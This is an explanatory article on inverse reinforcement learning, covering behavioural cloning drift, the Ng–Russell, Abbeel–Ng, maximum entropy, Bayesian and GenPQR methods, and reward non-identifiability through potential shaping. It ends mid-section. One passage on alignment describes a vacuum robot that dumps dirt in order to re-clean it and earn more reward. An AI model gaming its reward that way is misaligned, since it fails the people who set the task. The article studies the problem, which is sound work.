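# Inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a person's reward function, and whether it helps agents adapt and coordinate

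## The problem of inferring goals from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function that would explain a record of someone's behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and the person is assumed to act so as to make the total large over time. IRL is the inverse of reinforcement learning, in which a programmer supplies the reward function and an algorithm searches, largely by trial and error, for behaviour that scores well. Economists and psychologists study the inverse problem to understand the people they observe, while researchers in robotics and AI usually want to build a machine that can do a person's task or work alongside the person.

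A woman drives across a city to work each morning and always takes the ring road. An engineer with a year of her trips could build a car that copies her turns. The engineer could instead infer from the trips that she dislikes stop signs, and build a car that plans routes with few of them. The two cars drive the same way until a burst water main closes the ring road. Then the copying car has no recorded turn to follow, while the planning car can compute another route with few stop signs. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* to argue that inferred preferences generalise better than copied turns. But if the engineer inferred the wrong reason, and the woman took the ring road because of a bakery on it, the planning car will choose a detour that she would not have chosen.

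### The forward problem and the inverse one

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in a state s (the car's position and the traffic around it) and takes an action a (turn, or carry on). The dynamics p(s′ | s, a) give the probability that the next state is s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. The reward function r(s, a) gives the number earned at that step, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.729 of its face value. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Following a policy from a starting state s₀ yields an expected discounted total, the policy's value there:

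V(s₀) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The person who produced it is called the demonstrator or, in many papers, the expert, regardless of skill.

In the forward problem, the reward function is given and the task is to find the policy with the highest value. Chess is the usual example (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the algorithm has to discover how to play. The inverse problem starts from demonstrations, usually together with the dynamics, and the task is to find a reward function under which the demonstrator's behaviour is optimal or nearly optimal.

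Suppose, for example, that the driver loses 1 point for each minute on the road and w points for each stop sign. Minutes and stop signs are then the features of a route, and 1 and w are their weights. The ring road takes 12 minutes and has no stop signs, while the road through the centre takes 10 minutes and has four. Someone who knows that w = 1 can solve the forward problem by calculating that the driver would lose 12 points on the ring road and 14 through the centre, so she takes the ring road. An engineer who sees only that she takes the ring road can reason backwards that 12 < 10 + 4w, and so that w is greater than 0.5.

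That inequality helps even in a town where she has never driven. Given a 15-minute road without stop signs and a 13-minute road with five, she should take the first, because to her the second is worse than a 15.5-minute drive without stop signs. But the inequality doesn't pin down w closely enough to predict some other choices. If roadworks add four minutes to the ring road, a driver with w below 1.5 switches to the centre and a driver with w above 1.5 stays on the ring road, and the recorded trips fit both. The copied policy keeps to the ring road in either case, so it is right only if her w happens to be above 1.5.

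### Copying, and how its errors grow

The copying method is called behavioural cloning. The engineer collects pairs of states and actions from the demonstrations and trains a policy to give high probability to the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. This is ordinary supervised learning, like training a program to label photographs. It requires no model of the dynamics, no planning, and no assumption that the demonstrator was acting well.

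Copying a demonstrator's actions can fail because a policy's actions determine which states it encounters next. Dean Pomerleau ran into this problem in 1988 with ALVINN, a neural network trained on human driving to steer a van. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contained almost no examples of how to get back to it. A cloned policy that makes a small error ends up in a state slightly unlike its training data, errs a little more there, and drifts further from the demonstrator's behaviour.

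Suppose a cloned policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and never recovers from its first mistake. On average, it spends about half a step off course over 10 steps and about 37 steps off course over 100, which is about seventy times as many for a task ten times as long. In general, with an error rate ε and a horizon of H steps, the expected number of steps off course is at most about εH²/2, whereas it would be only εH for a policy that recovered immediately from each mistake.

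Imitation errors can grow faster when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles, than when they are choices from a list. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz and colleagues (2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator's policy and the cloned one are both simple and the control system looks benign. An error that doubles at every step, for example, is about a thousand times larger after ten. With discrete actions the growth is at most polynomial. Where the dynamics may be unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth, and this includes IRL if the learner has no further access to the environment. Any protection IRL offers against drift must therefore come largely from knowing the dynamics or practising in them, not from the reward function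 alone. Simchowitz and colleagues also showed that plain cloning can avoid the exponential growth if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of states.

It is less clear how often cloning does as badly in practice as the theory allows. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) examines cloning where the learner observes only part of the state, and reports that losses rose strongly with the horizon. Earlier work on similar tasks, using policies that could represent the demonstrator's behaviour, had found little such dependence. The comparison suggests that the deeper cause is policies that cannot express what the demonstrator does, more than a shortage of data. A well-known remedy is DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011. The engineer runs the cloned policy, asks the demonstrator what she would have done in each state it reached, adds her answers to the training data, and trains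 again. This requires the demonstrator to stay available.

Engineers have meanwhile made behavioural cloning work very well. According to *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (Park and Levine, 2026), it is the main basis of large-scale robot control today, and its success rests partly on tricks that nobody fully understands. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a run of actions before it consults its sensors again. On two simulated manipulation tasks, Park and Levine found that policies that chose a new action at every step failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions at a time succeeded. They trained both kinds on an unlimited stream of new demonstrations, so a shortage of data cannot explain the difference.

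Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) give part of an explanation in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, a study of 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They found that a person's action was easier to predict from the robot's camera images ten steps earlier than from the current ones. A policy that used these delayed observations did as well on these tasks as one that used chunks. This matters for IRL too, because its usual formal setting treats behaviour as a response to the current state, and people evidently respond with a lag.

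The drift is still real. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that low error on recorded data does not guarantee success when the policy runs, since success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up. But it also notes that cloning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the competing reinforcement-learning methods could not. Since copying can work this well, the case for inferring rewards has to rest on situations where the demonstrator's actions are no longer the right ones.

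### Where the idea came from

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. This work typically concerns single decisions, whereas IRL deals with sequences of decisions in which each choice affects later ones (AIhub, *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, 2023). Control engineers took up the sequential problem by 1964, when Rudolf Kalman asked under what conditions a given control rule for a linear system is optimal for some quadratic cost. This began the field of inverse optimal control.

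A third line of work, structural estimation, began in econometrics in the 1980s, and its key references include John Rust's papers of 1987 and 1994. It recovers the preferences and beliefs behind a sequence of choices, whereas a "reduced-form" model only summarises the choices. Rawat and Rust liken this difference to the one between IRL and behavioural cloning, and they illustrate the benefit of structural estimation with Danish car taxes. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past behaviour offers hardly any direct evidence of what a lower one would do. Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed how they would buy and trade cars under other rates. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel could leave most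 citizens better off, raise revenue and cut emissions. That conclusion is a prediction, but structural models have also been tested. Rawat and Rust cite Todd and Wolpin (2006), whose model, fitted only to the control group of a field experiment, accurately predicted how the treated group would change its behaviour.

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem in computer science: determine the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour and sensory inputs and a model of its environment. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented the first algorithms. Ng and Russell saw two uses for them, learning a skill from someone who has it and discovering what a natural system is optimising. McGill University (2024) lecture slides give the foraging of bees as an example of the second use. Many reward functions make the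 same behaviour optimal, a difficulty that Ng and Russell encountered and that has occupied the field ever since.

Their best-known argument for the approach is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. The succinctness is easy to believe, since the rules for winning at chess fit on a single page, which is too short for a good policy. The McGill slides list the claim of transferability as a presupposition of the method, which seems right. The claim holds almost by definition for the demonstrator's actual reward function, but whether it holds for one that an algorithm infers from a few hundred demonstrations is an empirical question.

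Alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, took up IRL because hand-written reward functions go wrong. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives the example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to dump the dirt and clean it up again, endlessly. People who clean rooms don't do this, so their behaviour is evidence against the reward, and a robot that learned from them could in principle avoid the mistake. Other goals are hard to write down at all. Christiano and colleagues remarked in 2017 that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on what reward would train a robot to scramble an egg. Russell has also suggested that machines might learn human ethical values by observing people. The more an agent does with an inferred reward, the more errors in that reward matter. A wrong reward that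 fits the demonstrations may cause considerable harm outside the setting where they were recorded, even if it is harmless there.

### What can be new about a situation

"Elsewhere" covers at least four different things, and a method that copes with one of them may fail at another.

Even when the task and dynamics stay the same, an agent may reach a state that the demonstrations never covered, such as an unfamiliar street in the driver's own city. A cloned policy has to extrapolate from actions in similar places. An inferred reward function also has to extrapolate, which it can do when the reward depends on properties, like speed limits, that varied across the recorded trips. But if the new street has a tram line and no recorded street had one, the demonstrations provide no evidence for how to weight tram lines, so the inferred reward gives no more guidance about them than the cloned policy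 does.

When the dynamics change, the same actions lead to different results, whether because of snow, a heavier load, or a robot arm that is shorter than the human arm it learned from. The argument for inferring rewards is most persuasive here, because the old reward and the new dynamics together define the new planning problem exactly, whereas the old policy solves one that no longer exists. But the inferred reward can still depend on the old dynamics. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose reward function is inferred from city traffic. If the inference has mixed the driver's preferences with the way city traffic moves, the car may fail on country roads just as a cloned policy would. The agent also needs a sound model of the new dynamics, since even an accurate reward will not necessarily produce good behaviour when the agent trains in a poor simulation.

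Suppose the driver wants to go to the airport instead of the office. A reward function defines a task, so the new task needs a new one, which can keep her dislike of stop signs but not the reward for reaching the office. With cloning, an engineer can train a policy on demonstrations that reached many different goals, giving it the goal as an additional input. Gammelli and colleagues expect such a policy to handle unfamiliar goals better than one that imitates behaviour serving a single reward.

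When two agents share a task, what happens next depends partly on each agent's choices. In chess, for example, the probability of the next position depends on the opponent's reply. A new partner therefore changes the dynamics the agent faces, and the partner also adapts to the agent. Knowing what the partner wants helps only if the agent also has some model of how the partner chooses actions based on those goals.

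### Three claims that need separate evidence

An agent can find a person's reward function, adapt well or work well with people without doing the other two, though it is easy to assume that each leads to the next.

Researchers can directly check whether an algorithm has recovered the true reward only when they wrote the reward function themselves and generated the demonstrations from it. With human demonstrators, the true reward is unknown and the evidence is indirect, chiefly whether the inferred reward predicts what the same person does under new conditions. Good performance on the original task doesn't show that the inferred reward is correct. Abbeel and Ng's (2004) method looks for a policy that accumulates nearly the same total of each feature as the demonstrator (the same minutes, the same stop signs). If her true reward is a weighted sum of those features, such a policy will score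 nearly as well as she does, even if the weights the algorithm settles on are wrong.

Testing whether IRL helps an agent adapt requires putting it in a changed environment and using the true reward to compare it with other agents that learned from the same demonstrations. Unlike a cloned policy, an IRL agent typically plans or practises in the new environment before the test, so part of any advantage may come from that preparation.

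Coordination can fail even when everyone's reward is common knowledge. Two people carrying a sofa towards a doorway want the same thing, and each knows that the other wants it, but they still have to settle who walks backwards. For that they need a convention or a good guess about each other's habits. An agent that had learned that its partner always goes first could get through the doorway without inferring any reward. To show that inferred rewards help agents coordinate, experimenters have to pair agents that infer rewards with partners they have never met, preferably people, and compare the results with those of agents that predict their partners using behavioural cloning.

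## How a reward is estimated from demonstrations

Most IRL algorithms start with a guess at the weights, compute how someone with those weights would behave, compare that behaviour with the demonstrations, adjust the weights to shrink the difference, and repeat. For the driver who uses the ring road, if the first guess is w = 0, meaning that stop signs don't bother her, the computed route is the ten-minute road through the centre, which has four stop signs. Her recorded trips have none, so the algorithm raises w. At w = 1 the computed route is the ring road, which matches her trips, so the algorithm stops.

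IRL needs more than recordings because it must compute the behaviour that a candidate reward would produce. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* that IRL methods commonly assume access to the environment's dynamics, so that the learner can try out any number of policies. The classical methods share this assumption and differ mainly in what they compare with the demonstrations and how they treat a demonstrator's mistakes.

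### A linear programme for a known policy

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins with a case so favourable that it needs no cycle. The environment has finitely many states, the engineer knows the dynamics, and the demonstrator's whole policy is known and optimal. Let R be the list of unknown rewards, one for each state, and let P_π be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator chooses the actions. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, V = R + γP_πV, and solving for V gives

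V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix. With the policy fixed, then, every value is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

(P_π(s) − P_a(s)) (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_π(s) and P_a(s) list the probabilities of the next state under the demonstrator's action and under the alternative. The inequality requires the demonstrator's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as the alternative's. Each inequality is linear in R, so standard linear-programming software can search for rewards that satisfy all of them.

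Setting every reward to zero (R = 0) always satisfies these conditions, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell therefore added two preferences. Their programme maximises the gap in value between the demonstrator's action and the next best one, summed over all states, minus a penalty of λ times the total size of the rewards. It also caps the size of each reward, since otherwise the gaps could grow without limit.

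An example with two rooms shows how much these additions contribute. A person always walks from the kitchen to the living room and stays there. The inequalities then require only that the living room's reward be at least as large as the kitchen's. With a cap of 1, the summed gap is twice the difference between the two rewards, so the programme returns +1 for the living room and −1 for the kitchen when λ is below 2, and zero for both when λ is above 2. Her behaviour establishes only which room she prefers, if either, and the cap and the penalty determine the numbers. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, likewise describe the gap and the penalty as choices that Ng and Russell made to get a unique answer.

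Another weakness is that engineers usually estimate the dynamics from data, and a reward that makes the demonstrator optimal under the estimated dynamics may not do so under the true ones. To address this, Komanduru and Honorio proposed an alternative programme that finds the smallest total reward for which the demonstrator's action beats every other action by at least 1 in every state. They proved that it succeeds with high probability given enough data, and that the amount required grows with the inverse square of the largest margin by which a suitably scaled reward can separate the demonstrator's actions from the rest. If that margin is zero, no finite amount of data is enough.

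Engineers rarely know a person's whole policy, so Ng and Russell also gave an algorithm that works from recorded trajectories and a list of features. As The Gradient describes it, the algorithm starts with a random policy and uses a linear programme to find feature weights under which the demonstrator outscores that policy by as much as possible. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the set of policies to compare, and chooses new weights under which the demonstrator outscores them all.

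### Matching feature totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) kept this cycle but aimed only to match the demonstrator's score, even if the inferred reward was wrong.

They assumed that the reward in a state is a weighted sum of known features, w · φ(s). A policy's expected discounted total of each feature forms a list of numbers, its feature expectations:

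μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γ φ(s₁) + γ² φ(s₂) + … ]

Because the reward is a weighted sum, the policy's value is the same weighted sum of its totals, w · μ(π). Suppose the trips of a self-driving car average 12.2 minutes and 0.1 stop signs, against the driver's 12 minutes and none. By her scoring the car does worse by 0.2 + 0.1w points, which is a small loss unless she hates stop signs enormously. The engineer can be confident of this without knowing w. In general, if μ_E stands for the demonstrator's totals, the difference in value is

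| w · μ(π) − w · μ_E | ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. If the weights have length at most 1 and the two lists of totals are within ε of each other, the loss is at most ε. The algorithm looks for such a policy as follows.

1. Estimate μ_E by averaging over the demonstrations, and pick any policy to start with.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the largest possible margin t.
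3. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, compute its feature totals, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

When the algorithm stops, the demonstrator beats the best collected policy by at most ε under any weights. This includes the demonstrator's true weights, so at least one collected policy does nearly as well as the demonstrator. An engineer can inspect the policies and pick one, or the agent can draw one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring its average totals close to μ_E.

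Abbeel and Ng proved that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. Their bound on the number of demonstrations is high, at about 19,000 for 15 features, a discount factor of 0.9, 95% confidence and a tolerated loss of a tenth of the largest possible score. In practice, one demonstration of each driving style was enough on a simulated highway with 15 features. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, and 30 rounds of the algorithm recognisably reproduced every style, including one in which the aim was to hit as many cars as possible.

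They also compared the method with copying on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, where the reward depended only on which of 64 large blocks the agent was in. IRL approached the demonstrator's score with far fewer demonstrations than the copying methods. But the IRL method was given the exact dynamics and the blocks, while one of the copying methods was a lookup table that acted at random in any cell it had not seen. The result shows how valuable a compact description of the reward can be when the engineer has the right one, but it is weaker evidence about how IRL compares with cloning as engineers now practise it.

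The guarantee covers the policy's score but doesn't constrain the weights. In the highway test, most of the inferred weights made sense. The algorithm penalized collisions when the driver was careful and rewarded them when the driver was trying to hit other cars. When the driver stayed in the middle lane and ignored all traffic, the algorithm gave collisions a very small positive weight. That did no harm on the simulated highway, but an engineer would have less reason to trust the weights on another road.

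### Choices with mistakes in them

People are inconsistent, and methods that assume every choice is exactly optimal handle this badly. Suppose a walker can reach the far side of a park by path A, which has length 4 and crosses 2 units of grass, or by path B, which has length 6 and crosses none. The reward of a path is minus its length minus w times the units of grass it crosses. If the walker takes B three times and A once, both choices are optimal only if w is 1, where the two paths tie. But a tie doesn't explain why the walker chose B more often.

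The usual remedy is to assume that the demonstrator is noisily rational, choosing better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(option) = exp(β × value of the option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, every option is equally likely regardless of its value, and when β is very large, the person almost always takes the best one. If path B is better than path A by 2 points, the walker takes B with probability 0.55 when β is 0.1, 0.88 when β is 1, and 0.99995 when β is 5. These probabilities depend only on differences in value, so adding 10 to the value of every option doesn't change them.

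β also determines how much a single choice reveals. A choice by someone with a β near zero is hardly evidence of anything, whereas one by someone with a high β can nearly rule out a hypothesis. But β and the reward always appear multiplied together, so a person with twice the β and half the reward behaves in exactly the same way. Engineers therefore usually fix β in advance, often at 1. The rule also treats mistakes as random and as rarer the more they cost, which is a strong assumption about human error.

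### Maximum entropy IRL

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) arrived at a rule of this kind by starting from a different problem. More than one behaviour can meet Abbeel and Ng's condition that the feature totals match. For example, if the park also had a path C, of length 5 with 1 unit of grass, a walker would average length 5 and 1 unit of grass per trip either by always taking C or by alternating between A and B.

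Ziebart and colleagues chose the distribution over paths that has the greatest entropy among all those that match the averages. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the averages require. In the example it gives each of the three paths a probability of one third. When the dynamics are deterministic, the distribution always has the form

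P(path) = exp(θ · f) / Z(θ)

where f lists the path's feature totals, θ lists the weights, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ · f) over all possible paths. This is the noisily rational rule with β = 1, applied to entire paths.

The remaining task is to find the weights under which the recorded paths are most probable. The average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is

L(θ) = average over demonstrations of log P(demonstrated path)

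and its gradient, the direction in which a small change of weights raises it fastest, is

∇L(θ) = demonstrated feature totals − expected feature totals under θ

If the demonstrator crossed less grass than the current weights predict, the reward weight on grass goes down, so the penalty w goes up. The walker with two paths took B three times and A once, crossing 0.5 units of grass per trip on average. With the penalty on length fixed at 1 and w starting at 1, the two paths have equal reward, so the model predicts 1 unit of grass per trip and w has to rise. At w = 2 the model predicts 0.24 units, which is too little, so w has to fall. The predicted and observed averages match at about w = 1.55, where the predicted probability of B is three quarters. For deterministic dynamics, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so the procedure does not get stuck at a wrong answer.

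If the walker had taken B every time, no finite w would balance the two sides, because the model always gives the grassy path some probability. The estimate of w would therefore increase without limit. Ziebart and colleagues used an optimisation procedure that in effect penalises large weights.

The number of paths grows exponentially with their length, so the algorithm calculates the expected totals without listing every path. It makes two passes through the states. The backward pass starts from the destination and adds up, for each state, the exponentiated rewards of all paths from there to the destination. Comparing these sums at a junction gives the probability of each turn. The forward pass starts from the origin and uses those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's expected visits by its features and adding up the results gives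 the expected totals.

The exponential rule can give different probabilities when applied to entire paths than when applied to one action at a time. Suppose that three equally good routes lead to a destination, and that at the first fork one road is route 3 while the other splits later into routes 1 and 2. A rule that scores each turn by the best route beyond it scores both roads equally, so it gives route 3 a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. The maximum entropy rule, which scores entire paths, gives each route a third. Ziebart and colleagues consider this an advantage, since equally good routes get equal probability however the road branches. It may not describe people better, though, because someone who decides at each junction might behave as the turn-by-turn rule predicts.

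When the dynamics involve chance, a path may turn out well through luck, and a formula that favours high-reward paths can wrongly count that luck as the demonstrator's choice. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on behaviour. Its successor, maximum causal entropy IRL, treats each choice as depending only on what the demonstrator had seen up to that point. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

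### Bayesian IRL

All of these methods return one set of weights or one policy, even if the demonstrations leave several possibilities open. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead computed a probability for every candidate reward function. They started from a prior, P(R), which expresses what seems likely before any observation, and updated it by Bayes' rule:

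P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(R) × exp( β × sum of Q*(s, a; R) over the observed pairs ) / Z(R)

Q*(s, a; R) is the total reward that a demonstrator with reward R would collect by taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Z(R) makes the probabilities of the available actions add up to 1 in each observed state. The formula applies the noisily rational rule to each observed action and multiplies the results.

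To illustrate the update with the walker, suppose that w is either 0 or 2, that both values are equally likely before we observe the walker's choice, and that β = 1. The walker takes path B, the long one without grass.

| | w = 0 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of path A | −4 | −8 |
| Reward of path B | −6 | −6 |
| Probability of choosing B | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Probability of this w beforehand | 0.5 | 0.5 |
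| After one choice of B | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| After two choices of B | 0.018 | 0.982 |

Each choice of B multiplies the odds in favour of w = 2 by e², or about 7.4, and each choice of A divides them by the same number. One trip by each path would leave the odds even. An indifferent walker could have taken B by accident, so the probability that w = 2 never reaches 1.

On a new map, the walker can choose between a path of length 5 with 1 unit of grass and a clean path of length 9. The short path scores −5 if w = 0 and −7 if w = 2, and the clean path scores −9 either way. An agent that has inferred these probabilities can therefore recommend the short path without settling the value of w. An agent that has instead learned "avoid grass" from the recorded trips takes the clean path, which scores 4 points lower if w = 0 and 2 points lower if w = 2.

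When the hypotheses disagree about the best path, the agent can average the candidate rewards, weighted by their probabilities, and follow the policy that is optimal for that average. Ramachandran and Amir proved that this policy has the smallest expected loss. After one choice of B, the average w is 1.76, so a path of length 5 with 1 unit of grass has a reward of −6.76, and a clean path of length 6 has a reward of −6. The agent should take the clean path. The theorem applies to an agent planning in the environment where it will act.

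The inference did better than the copy partly because the engineer supplied the knowledge that length lowers the reward. Suppose the list had included a third hypothesis, that the walker ignores grass and enjoys long walks, gaining 1 point per unit of length. This hypothesis gives path B a probability of 0.881, the same as w = 2, so no number of trips through the first park could separate the two. The inference went well because the list excluded this hypothesis, which favours the clean path of length 9 on the new map.

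An engineer can use the prior to state explicitly what they already know about the reward. For problems in which few states matter, Ramachandran and Amir suggested a prior that keeps most rewards near zero. For problems with a handful of goals, they suggested one with peaks at low and high values. They also showed that, when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under a prior of the first kind. In that case, the programme's penalty on large rewards acts as a prior belief that most rewards are near zero.

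In simulations with 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's, and its policies lost less reward. The demonstrators were deliberately imperfect. Some had stopped learning before reaching the best policy and others looked only a limited number of steps ahead, so the test favoured a method that allows for mistakes.

### The cost of planning inside the loop

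Computing the behaviour that a reward implies takes one line of arithmetic when there are two paths in a park, but in a larger environment it requires solving a planning problem. The methods differ greatly in how many of these problems they solve. Ng and Russell's basic programme solves none, because it takes the policy as given. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm solves one per round. Maximum entropy IRL needs a backward and a forward pass each time it adjusts the weights, with separate passes for each destination. When Ziebart and colleagues applied it to a road network with over 300,000 segments, they saved time by considering only a limited class of reasonably good routes.

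Bayesian IRL needs the most computation of the four. The probabilities have no simple formula when there are many states, so a program draws thousands of candidate rewards in a random walk that visits probable ones more often, and averages them. As *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out, the original algorithm and several of its successors must run forward reinforcement learning for every sampled reward. If one planning problem takes a minute, 10,000 samples take about a week. Ramachandran and Amir reduced the computation by making each step of the walk small, so that the best policy for one reward usually needs only slight changes for the next.

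*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoids the problem by computing rewards from action values. Computing values from a reward requires planning, but the reverse takes little computation. The value of an action in a given state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so subtracting that discounted value leaves the reward.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) takes planning out of the loop altogether, with a method called GenPQR. It assumes a noisily rational demonstrator with β = 1, for whom

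log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of an action if the demonstrator keeps choosing noisily afterwards, and V(s) is the same for every action in the state. First, a classifier is fitted to estimate the policy π, which is ordinary behavioural cloning. The difference between two actions' log probabilities is then the difference in their values. If a walker takes path B on 88.1% of trips and path A on the rest, B must be worth log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2 points more than A.

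For a single choice that is the entire calculation, apart from a constant. In a sequence of choices, an action's value also includes later rewards, which the method has to remove. It can do so only if the engineer fixes a reference point in each state, for instance that doing nothing earns zero. In general the engineer chooses a reference policy μ and states its average reward g(s) in every state. GenPQR then finds a function F that satisfies

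F(s, a) = log π(a | s) − g(s) + γ E[ F(s′, a′) ]

where s′ is the next state and a′ is an action drawn from μ. It starts with F = 0, computes the right-hand side for every recorded transition, fits a regression model to the results, and repeats with the new F. The reward follows directly:

r(s, a) = F(s, a) − (average of F(s, ·) under μ) + g(s)

The algorithm evaluates one fixed reference policy, using the recorded transitions instead of a model of the dynamics. It never searches for the best action or revises an estimate of the reward.

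In simulations, GenPQR recovered rewards more accurately than DeepPQR, an earlier method of the same type that requires one specific action with a known reward. With 200 recorded trajectories in which that action was rare, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, and it ran in about 30% less time. Both methods started from the same policy, which the researchers had estimated with adversarial IRL, a neural-network method. This comparison therefore isolates the reward-recovery step, but it doesn't measure how much computing time GenPQR saves over the classical methods. With 40 possible actions, DeepPQR's error rose above 4 while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

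GenPQR has difficulty with demonstrators who rarely make mistakes. The probability of an action they almost never take is close to zero, so small errors in estimating that probability become large errors in its logarithm. Ng and Russell's programme, by contrast, was designed for perfect demonstrators.

The analysis behind GenPQR also shows that a good fit to the demonstrations establishes little about the reward. Without a reference point, log π(a | s) is itself a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly, because it gives higher reward to the actions the demonstrator takes more often. Any cloned policy therefore provides an IRL solution with no further estimation. As long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same, that solution ranks other policies exactly as the correctly normalised reward would. If the dynamics change, the ranking can depend on the reference point,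 which the engineer chose and cannot verify from the demonstrations.

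## Why many rewards fit the same behaviour, and which carry over to new environments

Any constant reward, including zero, satisfies Ng and Russell's conditions. If the driver earned 5 points at every step, whether driving or parked, every policy would earn the same total, so this reward fits any recorded behaviour.

The feasible reward set contains every reward function consistent with the observed behaviour. For a demonstrator who always acts optimally, it is very large. It includes every constant reward, every positive multiple of the true reward, and a reward that gives one point for taking the demonstrator's action in each state and zero for any other action. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) uses similar rewards to show how little optimal behaviour reveals about the true reward. All of these rewards fit the recorded trips equally well.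 When the water main closes the ring road, an agent with a constant reward has no reason to prefer any detour, an agent with a multiple of the true reward picks the right one, and an agent rewarded for the recorded turns keeps trying to make them.

A noisily rational demonstrator reveals more about their reward than a perfectly rational one. Someone with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, so a consistent preference for some options rules out a constant reward. If the engineer fixes the rationality parameter β in advance, the frequencies of the choices also show how much the options differ in reward, which rules out multiples of the true reward. One family of alternative rewards still fits the behaviour, however many demonstrations the engineer collects.

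### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described this family in 1999. Take any function Φ that assigns a number, its potential, to each state, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

At each step the agent now receives the discounted potential of the state it enters and gives up the potential of the state it leaves. Over a whole trajectory these additions come to

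[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The sum telescopes because γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term. After T steps only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain, and the discount shrinks the second towards zero as T grows. What is left depends on the starting state but not on the agent's actions.

Every policy's value from a given starting state therefore shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies stays the same, and so does the behaviour of a noisily rational agent, which depends only on differences in value. Neither result depends on the dynamics, so potential shaping in this form is harmless in every environment.

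### How a shaped reward goes wrong

The problem arises when an algorithm stores the reward as a number for each state and action, as most of the methods in the previous section can. Suppose the driver reaches a junction where a right turn leads to her office and a left turn to a park. Stopping at the office earns her 10 points and ends the trip, stopping at the park earns nothing, and γ is 0.9. A right turn is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 points and a left turn is worth nothing. We then shape this reward with a potential of 10 at the office and 0 everywhere else.

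| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Turning right at the junction | 0 | 9 |
| Turning left at the junction | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping at the office | 10 | 0 |
| Stopping at the park | 0 | 0 |

Under both rewards, a right turn is worth 9 points in total and a left turn is worth nothing, so no recording of her trips can be evidence for one column over the other. The shaped reward gives her points at the junction for what she will find at the end of the road.

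Then the city rebuilds the junction so that the left turn leads to the office and the right turn to the park. An agent with the true reward turns left, but one with the shaped reward still expects 9 points for turning right, so it ends up at the park.

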